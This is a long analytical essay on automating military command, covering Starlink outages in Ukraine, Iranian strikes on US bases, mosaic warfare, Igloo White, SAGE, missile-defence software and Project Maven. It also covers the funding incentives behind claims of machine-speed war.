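On October 24 the Ukrainian defense ministry said that connections were stable again at over 400 kilometers an hour. But Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026) reports that, according to President Zelensky, a limit of 161 kilometers an hour was back along the entire front by November 12. The limit left interceptor drones too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered drones, some of which had got through.

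Accounts differ on who ordered the limits. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military and ultimately the president decide them. President Trump denied giving the order. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reported that SpaceX had acted at the White House's request, and the Pentagon declined to investigate.

In late 2025 a Russian drone unit used Starlink terminals to hit moving traffic on the highway that supplies Ukrainian forces in western Donbas. SpaceX blocked Russian users on February 1, 2026. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already weakening Russia's long-range attacks on supply routes but probably wouldn't stop the shorter-range ones. Russian forces turned to mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals.

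These outages are a real example of the model's shared relay, since one decision far from the front affected a whole army. A central program assigning every Ukrainian drone on October 14 would have lost contact with many of them at once. Ukraine's crews lost drones and missions, but they could keep fighting with radios, cables and their last agreed plans. However, one day is a short test, and a complete shutdown would be far worse.

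The outages don't favor human headquarters over machine ones, either. Meduza describes Ukraine's whole command system as directly dependent on satellite links, and a general who can't reach a brigade is as cut off from it as a program would be. The outages are an argument against running a force from one place, whether a person or a program is in command.

### Iranian strikes on American bases

An enemy with missiles can attack the links physically. Scanlon (2026) reported in Defense News that between February 28 and the end of March 2026, Iran struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft at at least seven US bases in five Gulf countries. The attacks on communications began on the first day, with a drone strike on the naval base in Bahrain. On March 13, Iran damaged five refueling tankers on the ground at a base in Saudi Arabia. Two weeks later, at the same base, it damaged an E-3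 Sentry, an aircraft that carries a large radar and controllers who direct other aircraft.

By then Iran was firing far fewer missiles and drones, and its remaining attacks concentrated on this kind of equipment. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks Iran was deliberately trying to hit the things that American airpower depends on. Joe Costa, a former Pentagon planning official, pointed out that a stationary target on the ground is much easier to hit than a plane in the air. Both explanations can be right, because big antennas and parked aircraft are both valuable and stationary.

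Iran's strikes did not break American command. US forces kept hitting roughly 280 targets a day through the last weeks of the 38-day campaign, and they could bring in replacements from elsewhere in the world, so skeptics can't cite the campaign as a case of a force losing central command. But China has many more missiles than Iran, and Iran's choice of targets is a fair indication of what China would aim at. A military that ran all its command through one program would give an enemy only a few data centers, terminals and relays to attack.

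### Fitting command to the links

Clark and colleagues, who designed mosaic warfare, assume that an enemy will try to disrupt communications and often succeed. They write that centralized decision-making "will likely be neither possible nor desirable" in such a war. They suggest that the Pentagon's communications networks have disappointed partly because planners first decided who should command whom and then tried to build a network to match.

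They propose the reverse, under the name "context-centric C3" (the three Cs are command, control and communications). Each commander directs the forces within reach. Suppose one headquarters is running 100 drones, boats and ground teams when jamming splits them into groups of 45, 35 and 20. Roughly, the design works like this:

1. The control software, which runs on every unit, works out who can still talk to whom.
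2. It forms a cell around each group and puts the cell under a human commander, who may be quite junior.
3. It keeps closely related tasks under one commander, and leaves out units that are too hard to reach or that the tasks don't require.
4. Each commander pursues the last instructions from above, with the software proposing plans.
5. The cells exchange data whenever a link reopens. In between, each relies on its own sensors and on predictions of what the others are doing.

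Each unit needs a link to only one neighbor, which passes messages on, so the design splits one network of 100 into several smaller ones. It is also close to mission command, with software doing the work of the staff that a junior officer doesn't have.

The people who did most to develop the overload argument reject a single commander, human or machine, for the whole force, which is a large concession to the skeptics.

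Their answer also has weaknesses. Predictions of what other cells are doing go out of date quickly. After 15 minutes of silence, a unit that can move at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within ten kilometers of its last known position. That is an area of 314 square kilometers, and it quadruples after half an hour. The prediction will be much better if the unit is following an agreed plan, but units usually depart from the plan when something has gone wrong. An enemy who understands the system might also jam particular links to control where the force splits, for instance by separating the missiles from the drones that find their targets.

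The wargames didn't test much of this. They included some jamming, but Clark and colleagues assumed that all the units could exchange data despite using different equipment, and that at least one unit in each force could hear from its commander periodically.

### Many copies of one planner

Advocates of automated command have a better reply than improving the radios, because software is easy to copy. A military could put a software planner in every cell instead of a junior officer. Jamming would then do no more harm to machine command than to human command, and possibly less, because two copies of a program may predict each other better than two officers would.

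Copies with different information can still make incompatible plans. If the link between two cells fails while both can see the same enemy battery, both may attack it, or each may leave it to the other. Computer scientists have proved, in the CAP theorem, that when a network splits, a system that stores shared data cannot guarantee both that every part keeps answering requests and that every answer reflects the latest update. A cell that loses its link can either wait for it to return or act on information that may be out of date.

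The theorem also applies to human staffs, and programs could use the same partial remedy, unit boundaries. Broken links are therefore a strong argument against putting one machine in command of everything, but only a weak argument against dividing command among many machines. Skeptics need other reasons to object to that division, such as the question of who is responsible for mistakes.

### Why jamming encourages autonomous weapons

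Russian forces now have jammers at every level of their army, including short-range ones on individual vehicles and fighting positions, according to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*. By the jamming formula, even a small jammer on the target is useful, because it interferes most in the last few seconds of an attack, when the operator most needs the link. For example, a truck under attack might carry a jammer with a hundredth of the operator's power. When the drone is 100 meters from the truck and ten kilometers from its operator, the jamming is again 100 times as strong as the signal.

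Terminal guidance gets around this. The operator marks the truck on the screen while the picture is still clear, and software on the drone tracks the truck and steers the rest of the way. Autonomous navigation helps earlier in the flight, for example by comparing the camera's view with a stored map when satellite navigation fails. Both are forms of on-board autonomy, in which a weapon uses its own sensors and software to act without a live link.

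Ukraine has moved quickly toward AI guidance for drones. It wanted half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have some form of it, up from less than 1 percent before, according to The Reset's *Drone Wars*. This purchasing goal doesn't show how many attacks used AI guidance, and "some form" could cover anything from holding a course to finding a target. Still, manufacturers can fit the equipment to cheap existing drones, so it could spread fast.

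Before the guidance software takes over, a person has decided that a particular truck is worth a drone and that it is time to strike. The software only steers the drone to that target, so it is no more exercising command than a ship's defensive gun is.

The distinction is harder to maintain when the operator chooses an area instead of a target. The number of vehicles a drone might encounter grows roughly in proportion to search area multiplied by search time. An operator who tells it to hit any tank within one square kilometer in the next five minutes has practically picked the tank. With 400 square kilometers and six hours, the product is 28,800 times as large, and the software chooses which attacks to make. That is automated command on a small scale, and a military could reach it gradually by enlarging the search area a little after each period of heavy jamming.

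Designers also have to decide what a drone does when its link fails. Turning back is the cautious choice, but Secret's unit has learned to exploit it. The unit jams a Russian drone until it turns around, stops jamming so that it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. A drone that continues its attack cannot be stopped this way, but nobody can call it off if a bus pulls up beside the truck it is targeting. Jamming therefore makes the cautious setting less effective, which gives both sides a reason to abandon it.

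The speed limits on Starshield add to the pressure to automate, because an interceptor that could finish the chase with its own camera would not need a satellite link at 300 kilometers an hour. This is probably one of the easier cases for autonomy, since the target is a drone with nobody aboard. But an interceptor that picked the wrong target could still bring down a friendly aircraft.

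## Operation Igloo White and later attempts to automate the path from sensor to weapon

In the late 1960s, the US Air Force scattered simple sensors along the jungle roads of southern Laos, relayed their signals to a single building in Thailand, and used computers there to find trucks for its aircraft to bomb. Unlike an interceptor that finishes a chase with its own camera, this system needed a headquarters to interpret what its sensors detected. The operation, best known as Igloo White, failed partly because cheap tricks defeated its expensive electronics. Skeptics often cite it for this, but the tricks were not the main reason it failed, and in one place the sensors worked very well.

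### From a fence to a field of sensors

North Vietnam supplied its war in the South largely along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and wanted another way to stop the traffic. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), he seized on a suggestion from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, for a 160-mile barrier of mines, barbed wire, ditches and strongpoints. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the barrier would take six or seven divisions to secure and up to four years to finish.

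That summer a group of university scientists called the Jasons worked out a version for Laos that relied on sensors and aircraft instead of troops. They put the cost at about $800 million, not counting the aircraft. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), the Air Force's official history, recounts that they also warned that North Vietnam could trick the sensors, sweep the mines, bring in antiaircraft guns and find new routes, all of which it did.

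McNamara appointed a general to build the system before the Joint Chiefs had finished evaluating the scientists' report. The program had such high priority that, according to one member, the Army would have quickly delivered almost anything the program requested. The engineers briefly considered training pigeons to carry explosives onto trucks, but the birds couldn't distinguish communist trucks from others. The sensors in Laos went into service in December 1967. Early in 1968, North Vietnamese artillery stopped work on the manned part of the barrier, in South Vietnam.

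### How a truck became a target

Gatlin (1968), in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, a declassified Air Force report, described how the process worked that March:

1. Aircraft dropped sensors beside a road in strings of four to eight. An acoustic sensor hung in the trees by its parachute and picked up sounds. A seismic one buried its nose in the soil and picked up vibrations.
2. Each sensor radioed its own code to an EC-121, a converted airliner with a crew of about 20 that circled in eight-hour shifts. The aircraft relayed the signals to a surveillance center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand.
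3. Every five minutes a computer there printed a new sheet for each of four officers, most of them lieutenants. The sheet listed, minute by minute for the past 50 minutes, how much of the time each sensor had been active.
4. The officer looked for a pattern that might be a convoy. Thunderstorms, animals, gunfire and faulty electronics also set the sensors off.
5. The center reported a suspected convoy to controllers aboard a C-130 transport over Laos. They could send a forward air controller, a pilot in a small plane, to look for the trucks and call in an attack.

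The calculation in the fourth step was simple. If two sensors a distance d apart start up a time t apart, the convoy's speed is

v = d/t

In one of Gatlin's examples, an officer identified five trucks driving north at 17 kilometers an hour. The time each sensor stayed active indicated the number of trucks. Two sensors 750 meters apart would give that speed if the second started about two minutes and 40 seconds after the first. At that speed, the convoy should reach a point five kilometers up the road in about 18 minutes. If the officer had overestimated the speed by 10 percent, the convoy would be nearly half a kilometer short of that point at the predicted time.

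The officer also had to know where the sensors were. Navy patrol planes dropped many of the early ones, and their average errors along the flight path ranged from 262 to 715 meters. Crews photographed each drop so that analysts could work out where the sensor had landed.

Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon engineer who visited in May 1968, wrote that the data reached the analysts "untouched by human hands". He found it as hard to resist the place as to be an agnostic in Notre Dame. But people still recognized the convoys, checked them and decided whether to attack, so the Air Force had automated the reporting and some of the calculation but not command.

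Commando Bolt, a technique used heavily in the dry season of 1969–70, was the closest Igloo White came to removing the need for a person to see the target. An officer at a console estimated a convoy's size and speed, and the computer worked out when the trucks would pass a point chosen in advance. A controller radioed the details to an approaching jet. A small computer in the cockpit gave the crew the course, height and speed needed to bomb that point at that moment, so an Air Force crew could attack without seeing a truck.

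The Air Force had also let the center direct strike aircraft itself during most of the previous season, then put airborne controllers back between the center and the aircraft. Mountains blocked the center's radio signals, and pilots preferred dealing with other fliers. General David Jones, a senior officer in the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war over southern Laos, later complained that the "sensor business" had been "trying to run the show".

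### The first four months

By March 24, 1968, the center had reported 3,964 possible convoys. Forward air controllers confirmed 446 of them, and aircraft attacked 370.

Most of the unconfirmed reports were never checked, so the system was not necessarily wrong nine times out of ten. Gatlin gives the reasons why 1,114 reports went unconfirmed in January. In 374 cases a pilot looked and saw nothing, and in 155 the weather was too bad. Nearly all the rest, more than half the total, went unchecked because aircraft were already attacking something else, other operations were under way in the area, or no controller was free. Pilots confirmed 79 reports that month, so they found trucks about one time in six when they looked. Even that figure may understate the system's accuracy, since a pilot over jungle at night can easily miss a truck.

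The roads were so full that winter that pilots could find more trucks by eye than they could bomb. In the earlier formula for strikes per day, T was already larger than S, and the computers were adding to T. Automating the lieutenants' job or the controllers' approval would have done little for the campaign while aircraft limited the number of strikes.

The lieutenants complained instead about seldom learning whether a convoy they had reported was real, and every one Gatlin interviewed wanted more feedback. Without it, they had little chance of getting better at distinguishing trucks from thunder.

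Much of the equipment also worked badly. No type of sensor had met its specifications by the end of March. The acoustic sensors lasted six or seven days on average instead of ten, though one transmitted for 55 days and tied up one of only 837 available codes. Of the 886 sensors that aircraft had dropped to detect trucks, 177 still worked on March 23. Tiny "gravel" mines, which were supposed to make a noise that the microphones could pick up when someone stepped on them, stopped working in the humidity. A colonel demonstrated this by driving a staff car over some of them without setting any off.

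Engineers fixed many of Igloo White's early problems. From October 1968, new sensors could stay silent until the center signaled them, which saved their batteries. Later models let analysts switch on a microphone to check what a seismic sensor had detected. By 1972 the cheapest model cost $619, and the network eventually used about 20,000 sensors. The United States spent $1.68 billion on surveillance equipment, $450 million on laser-guided bombs and aircraft modifications, and about $200 million a year to run the system.

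### Counting trucks

The Air Force measured the campaign mainly by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged, and that count rose each year until 1971. Senate staff reported in 1971 that most US officials discounted the totals by about 30 percent, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut them by 75 percent, using a formula that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
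|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,009 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,032 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,926 | 14,600 | 5,200 |

The claims came mostly from aircrews firing at night. One wing commander said that his crews counted a truck as destroyed only if it blew up or burned, but a fire under trees could be a truck, a fuel drum or a bomb going off. AC-130 gunships claimed 12,741 of the trucks in the 1970–71 total. Their crews tried to tape the results, but the fires blinded the cameras, and interpreters could verify at most half of the reported hits. The year before, reconnaissance jets had photographed the roads early each morning to check the previous night's claims. In six weeks they confirmed seven of 103 reported kills, but the Air Force left its totals unchanged. North Vietnamese crews may have dragged the wrecks away, and because the maps were poor, the jets may have photographed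 the wrong stretch of road.

A claim can exceed the number of trucks in existence without being false, because an army replaces its losses and the same truck can be damaged twice. The rough balance is

trucks at the end = trucks at the start + imports − trucks destroyed

An officer in the air control center recalled that by early 1971, claims were approaching 10,000 trucks destroyed and a similar number damaged. North Vietnam had imported fewer than 6,000 trucks in each of the previous three years. If the claims were right, its fleet should have been shrinking fast. Yet at the end of that season, analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that about 3,375 trucks were still operating on the trail at any one time. The season's claims were six times that number, and Senate staff noted that they exceeded the US embassy's estimate of the number of trucks in all of North Vietnam.

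The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has defended the claims. He found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force said it had destroyed in Laos. That would make sense if Hanoi was replacing its losses, and its orders did jump in 1971. But Nalty points out that Hanoi was also preparing a large invasion, which would have required trucks anyway, and that most of the Soviet trucks arrived more than six weeks before the invasion began. The match shows that the claims were not absurd, but it is weak evidence that they were right.

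The Air Force's estimates of how much cargo it had stopped also rested on assumptions it could change at will. In 1969–70 its analysts credited each secondary explosion (a blast that a bomb sets off in something on the ground) with destroying 750 pounds of supplies. On March 24, 1970, they raised the figure to 1,000 pounds because new intelligence suggested the dumps were fuller. The new figure may have been more accurate, but it made every later explosion count for a third more. Seventh Air Force also used a formula to estimate that air strikes had killed 20,723 people in the 1968–69 season, a method Nalty calls "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics".

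### How much got through

The Air Force estimated that 60,158 tons of cargo entered the trail in the 1970–71 season. Estimates of how much reached South Vietnam differ enormously. For comparison, Seventh Air Force analysts estimated in 1969 that the enemy needed 43 tons a day for normal military activity.

| Source of the estimate | Share that got through | Tons a day over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
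| Seventh Air Force, 1971 | 11.7% | 39 |
| William Momyer, its former commander, a few years later | about 25% | 84 |
| Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst, for the war as a whole | over two-thirds | over 220 |

The campaign had pushed supplies slightly below what the enemy needed by the first estimate, but the enemy had twice what it needed by Momyer's and at least five times by Thayer's. The comparison is rough because Thayer was not writing specifically about this season and the enemy's needs may have changed since 1969. Still, the Air Force could not tell from its own data whether it was winning.

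Even with a perfect count of trucks, the larger problem would have remained that North Vietnam decided when to fight in the South. If supplies ran low, its units could avoid battle until stocks recovered, and its allies paid for most of the equipment it lost. The CIA argued that the fighting in South Vietnam was the only valid measure of the bombing, and that the enemy kept the initiative there.

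On March 30, 1972, North Vietnam gave up this advantage by launching a full invasion. Its divisions used up supplies every day and could no longer wait for more, while American aircraft attacked the ports, railways and roads behind them. Nalty concludes that interdiction could not succeed unless the enemy was also losing men and supplies in ground combat. Bombing supply lines became more effective because North Vietnam changed how it fought, not because of sensors or computers.

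### Tricks and blind spots

North Vietnamese troops did fool some of the sensors. They hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse a chemical detector of human sweat and urine, drove animals along the trail, and may have played recordings of truck engines. They learned to recognize a sensor drop because the plane dived at a shallower angle than on a bombing run. (One recording caught a sergeant ordering a soldier up a tree for a sensor's parachute, which he wanted his girlfriend to make into a dress.)

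Gaps in the Air Force's schedule probably helped the North Vietnamese more. Fighter-bombers tended to return to base late in the afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts. The black-painted gunships avoided heavily defended areas until full darkness because anti-aircraft gunners could see them against a pale sky. North Vietnam ran convoys in the hours between, especially in the last season.

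The most serious weakness was that the sensors could detect traffic only on roads where they had been dropped. North Vietnam was building one or two miles of new road a day even at the height of the bombing, much of it under trellises of vines and potted plants. After January 1972 the sensors detected far fewer trucks in southern Laos, and within three months tanks that had come down the trail undetected were fighting in South Vietnam. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told his commander that the network had covered only known roads. A lack of signals could mean that the trucks had stopped or that they had taken another route, and the computer had no data to distinguish the two.

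### Why the sensors worked at Khe Sanh

The same early sensors did much better at Khe Sanh, a Marine base in South Vietnam that North Vietnamese troops surrounded in January 1968. To help defend it, the Air Force diverted the sensors meant to detect soldiers on the trail. By March 24 they had produced 2,406 possible targets around the base, and the center had passed nearly all of them to the Marines. After sensors detected troops approaching a hilltop outpost one night, artillery broke up the attack. Part of the attacking force apparently crossed ground without sensors and stormed another hill, where the Marines beat it back only after savage fighting. The base commander, Colonel David Lownds, said the sensors had done the work of manned outposts and saved lives, though he didn't think they solved every problem of defense.

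The technology was no better there than in Laos. But the attackers had to come to one small place by a few routes, and the Marines had guns in range that could fire within minutes. A false alarm wasted some shells, whereas over the trail it could waste a flight. The Marines could also easily tell whether the defense was succeeding, because they still held the base.

Other evidence also favors the system. In a 1969 survey of 159 officers and aircrew, 73 percent rated the center's contribution to the previous season's campaign as valuable or highly valuable. The Air Force lost 541 aircraft bombing North Vietnam and fewer than a third as many in the dry-season campaigns over the trail. But General Alton Slay, who took part in the last campaign, said he doubted anyone could prove that Commando Bolt, the most automated technique, had killed "a single truck", although the official claim for one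 season was hundreds.

### SAGE

The Air Force had already built a much larger system for guiding weapons by computer. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, began operating in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. It linked radars across the continent to some two dozen control centers. Its computers, each with tens of thousands of vacuum tubes, combined the radar tracks on a screen, and an operator chose a target by pointing a light gun at it. The system could then steer some fighters by sending commands to their autopilots.

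The computers worked, and SAGE stayed in service until the early 1980s. Engineers also learned a great deal from it about networks and interactive displays. It is less certain that SAGE could have stopped a bomber attack, because Soviet aircraft would have jammed the radars, and many of the mock attackers in large exercises in the early 1960s seem to have got through. By then the question was becoming less important, because the Soviet Union had begun to deploy intercontinental missiles, which SAGE could not stop. The United States had completed an expensive defense against what was no longer the main threat, and faster computers would not have changed that.

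### Parnas and missile defense

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against those missiles. Two years later David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military programs, resigned from the panel advising on its battle-management software. The software would have had to track thousands of warheads and decoys and assign weapons to them within minutes. Parnas published his reasons for resigning in a series of short essays.

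Parnas argued that the United States might build the software and never have good reason to trust it. Programmers could not know in advance what decoys and tactics the Soviet Union would use, and nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war. Large programs normally become reliable because people use them, find the errors and fix them, but a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could fix anything. Other computer scientists replied that a looser design, in which groups of weapons worked with little central coordination, would be easier to test in parts. Parnas thought such a design would still need trustworthy software.

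The United States never built the shield, and the program in its original form ended in 1993. Cost, unproven weapons and the end of the Cold War would probably have been enough to stop it, so its failure doesn't prove Parnas right.

A later accident illustrates his point better. The Patriot missile system counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction that binary numbers cannot represent exactly, and each tick introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. One battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, ran for 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, during the Gulf War of 1991:

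3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

An Iraqi Scud missile covers more than 500 meters in that time. The system looked for it in the wrong part of the sky, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Patriot and other missile defenses have since shot down many real missiles, so skeptics can't cite Parnas to show that such software never works. But these systems have faced repeated attacks with time for repairs in between, which Parnas said a nuclear shield would not have. AI can now help prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which removes some kinds of error, but it cannot prove that the specification describes what an enemy will do.

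### The digitized army

In the 1990s the US Army expected digital maps and messages to make its units deadlier, safer and faster. In March 1997 it sent a brigade with computers in its vehicles against the resident opposing force at its training center in the California desert. The brigade showed no clear improvement over ordinary brigades. The radios and software were immature, and well under half of the digital messages arrived.

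The Army had largely fixed this by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, having moved much of the traffic to satellites. Soldiers valued being able to see other American vehicles on a screen, which the network could display because those vehicles transmitted their own positions. Iraqi tanks did not, so they were harder to locate. Ernest Marcone, whose battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad, later said he had received almost no warning of the large Iraqi armored force that attacked him there during the night.

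### Joint all-domain command

Since about 2019 the Pentagon has pursued a more ambitious version called joint all-domain command and control. The goal is to connect each service's sensors to the other services' weapons so that, for example, an Air Force drone could find a target for an Army rocket.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in January 2023 that the Defense Department had not yet settled which existing systems would contribute or what the whole effort would cost. In February 2024 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced that a first usable version was ready. The GAO reported in April 2025 that the department still lacked a framework to guide its investments or measure its progress. The services were still developing their own projects, and classification rules made it hard for them to share data with each other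 and with allies.

The audits show that the Pentagon could not say how far the program had progressed. The Air Force had a similar problem measuring progress in Laos, although it had a wrong number rather than none. The audits do not show that the technology fails, and the program has produced working parts.

### Maven's recovery

Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, at first resembled the earlier projects in this section. Kraus (2026) traces its history in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who became its founding director, wanted AI to analyze drone video. For a demonstration, a startup accepted $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared. The project officially began in April 2017 and sent its first algorithms to American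 special operations troops in Somalia later that year.

The troops found the software useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor worked with them, and over time they found that the software could sometimes help. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. In 2018 Google employees protested the company's role in Maven, and Google let its contract end the next year.

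The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", with locations and times. It sent 70 on some days and once sent 267. Also in 2022, a sharp skeptic of the project took charge of the agency that had absorbed much of it, and within a few years he had come to support it. By 2026 Maven was supporting the air campaign against Iran.

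A skeptic who predicted in 2018 that Maven would fail as Igloo White had would have been wrong. Lists of failed military automation leave out successes, such as the ship's defensive gun, because cautionary histories don't cover equipment that works. Predictions based on such a list are therefore bound to be too pessimistic. The list also mixes very different kinds of failure.

### Which failures better computers can fix

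Problems with sensor batteries, lost messages and false detections are technical, and engineers have a good record of fixing such problems once people use the equipment and complain. Maven had an advantage here over Igloo White because people could check its detections quickly. If 45 of every 100 detections are right and a person needs five seconds to compare each one with the video, checking all 100 takes a little over eight minutes and finds 45 real objects. In Laos, checking one suspected convoy required an aircraft and a pilot, and the lieutenants rarely heard the result.

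Automating command would remove the person who checks the software's conclusions, and that person can become less careful as the software improves. One officer described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Better technology solves only part of the measurement problem. A drone can now stay above a truck and film it burning, which might have exposed many of the false claims of 1971, but the footage doesn't show whether losing the truck mattered. The corps' record of 267 points of interest in a day is a count of what it sent, and doesn't show how many the Ukrainians hit or what difference the hits made. The count of targets struck in Iran doesn't show what difference the strikes made either. Militaries will be tempted to use such numbers anyway, because the software produces them automatically.

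Failures of strategy are the hardest to blame on a computer or to fix with one. SAGE was designed for the wrong threat. Igloo White tried to cut off supplies to a North Vietnamese army that could wait out shortages by choosing not to fight. The Russian army that Maven helped to target in 2022 could not do this as easily, because it was fighting along a long front and using up shells every day. That may explain some of Maven's success in Ukraine, along with the better software.

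## Who gains from claims of machine-speed war

Large counts of targets and users help anyone selling software or defending a budget. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay explains why these people tend to win arguments about military AI. When a government invests, a few contractors and officials collect most of the benefit, while the risks and doubts are spread across a much larger group in which hardly anyone has a strong reason to speak up. Few outsiders understand the technology well enough to judge what sellers say about it. Lindsay calls this "a recipe for the private capture of public resources". Parnas encountered the same attitude in the missile-defense program, where people told him that nobody could build the software but that the money might fund good research.

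A $1 billion contract costs each US resident about $3, while the winning company receives the full amount and can pay for demonstrations and hire lobbyists and retired generals. A resident has little reason to spend a week studying targeting software to save $3. Soldiers and civilians have far more at stake if the software works badly, but most of them will never see it.

Secrecy makes the claims even harder to check. Maven's budget is secret, and the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, according to Kraus. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed in Iran, so the article cited the pace of the strikes instead and assumed that Maven had played a central part. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the software's error rates could exploit them, but it also protects software that doesn't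 work.

### The money

| When | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $513 million | Award to Palantir for wider access to Maven at combatant commands |
| May 2025 | $795 million | Increase in the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract |
| May 2025 | $28 million | Palantir contract for analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) |
| 2027 budget request | $2.3 billion | Maven and a related battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network |

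The 2024 figure comes from Breaking Defense and the 2027 request from CSIS. Breaking Defense described the Army as buying $795 million of new licenses, but MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reported a higher contract ceiling, which is the most the government may order, not what it has spent.

Maven is a small part of the spending on AI-enabled command and control. Kraus puts the Pentagon's latest request for it at $58.5 billion, more than twice what the munitions for the Iran war had cost by the end of June.

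### Vendors and investors

Maven mattered to Palantir well before the work was profitable. The company's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Manson said in an interview that the early work paid little but gave the company a foothold (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). Palantir also hired from the middle ranks, close to the people who use its software, while older contractors tended to hire more senior officers. Some people accused Cukor, Maven's founding director, of favoring Palantir. He disputes this and never went to work for the company, and Manson knows of no finding against him.

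Defense One reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, recommends a digital marketplace where new vendors can satisfy the requirement for competition with a five-minute video. Stanley says choosing a vendor this way can take days instead of months. That is sensible for cheap trials, and the software still needs security approval, which can stretch the whole process to 18 months. But in a five-minute video, a vendor can show an attractive interface much more easily than it can show how often the software makes errors.

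Venture capital gives startups a further reason to promise a lot. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and loses everything on nine. The fund profits only if the tenth returns more than $100 million. A tool that saves one staff section two hours a day is unlikely to earn that much, but software that every headquarters must buy to avoid losing the next war might. Founders who need money therefore have a reason to predict machine-speed war even if they have so far built only a modest staff tool.

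Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that investors also change military norms. She says venture capital brings a preference for rapid growth and a tolerance for failure, which armed forces begin to treat as virtues. Tolerating failure is more dangerous with weapons than with companies, because a failed weapon may kill people who never agreed to the experiment. But private investors also fund prototypes, some of which work, that the Pentagon might have taken a decade to specify.

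### Services and officials

Armed services were competing for missions and money long before AI. In the 1920s, airpower enthusiasts promised to defeat enemies by bombing their industry, a promise that also supported the case for air forces independent of armies. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, see a similar contest behind today's targeting systems and argue that efficiency has become a cover for institutional control.

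Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that a headquarters records what its sensors and software can measure, and the people who run that system then get to define good performance. They say officers whose knowledge doesn't fit into a database lose influence, even if that knowledge would have helped to win the war. Their example is the Human Terrain Teams, which the United States sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge. Commanders arguably set aside the teams' work as remote surveillance and targeting took over.

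That example is weaker than it looks, because the teams also had a reputation for uneven research and poor management. The theory is also hard to test, since a service that cared only about winning would buy many of the same computers. But Barrett-Taylor and Wilde are right to separate efficiency, which saves time and labor, from efficacy, which achieves the aim of the war. Even a well-run project can easily confuse the two. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its developers by how efficient targeting became instead of by software milestones. This was a better test than most programs face, but it didn't measure the effect on the enemy.

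Maven also involved a contest over who would own it. According to Manson, Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence agencies and deliver AI straight to the people running operations. Responsibility has since moved out of the Pentagon's intelligence office. It was first split between NGA and the chief digital and AI office, then given to the AI office alone in March 2026. The memo ordering that last move also made Maven a program of record, with its own budget line. It promised "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" for commanders to win wars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

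Officials who ask for money need evidence of demand. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, announced that 1.5 million of the department's people were using AI. In the same appearance, he argued for more computing capacity, for which the department wants close to $30 billion (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

### Think tanks and critics

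Michael was speaking at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The event page, Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), lists panelists from Lockheed Martin, General Atomics and the boat maker Saronic, and invites sponsors for a related defense conference. Michael's interviewer was Dan Patt, who cowrote the mosaic warfare report. All this is public and normal in Washington, and it doesn't show that anyone distorted the truth. One panelist, Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of wireless companies, even complained that a new government security tool built on a language model was stripping attachments from emails sent to him.

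Access probably influences researchers more than sponsorship does, because anyone who wants to describe a secret system depends on the people who built it. CSIS's explainer on Maven drew on unpublished Palantir documents and concluded that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cited no test of either. CSIS also published the missile counts that did the most to weaken the idea of unlimited strikes, however, so its output doesn't follow any one sponsor's interest.

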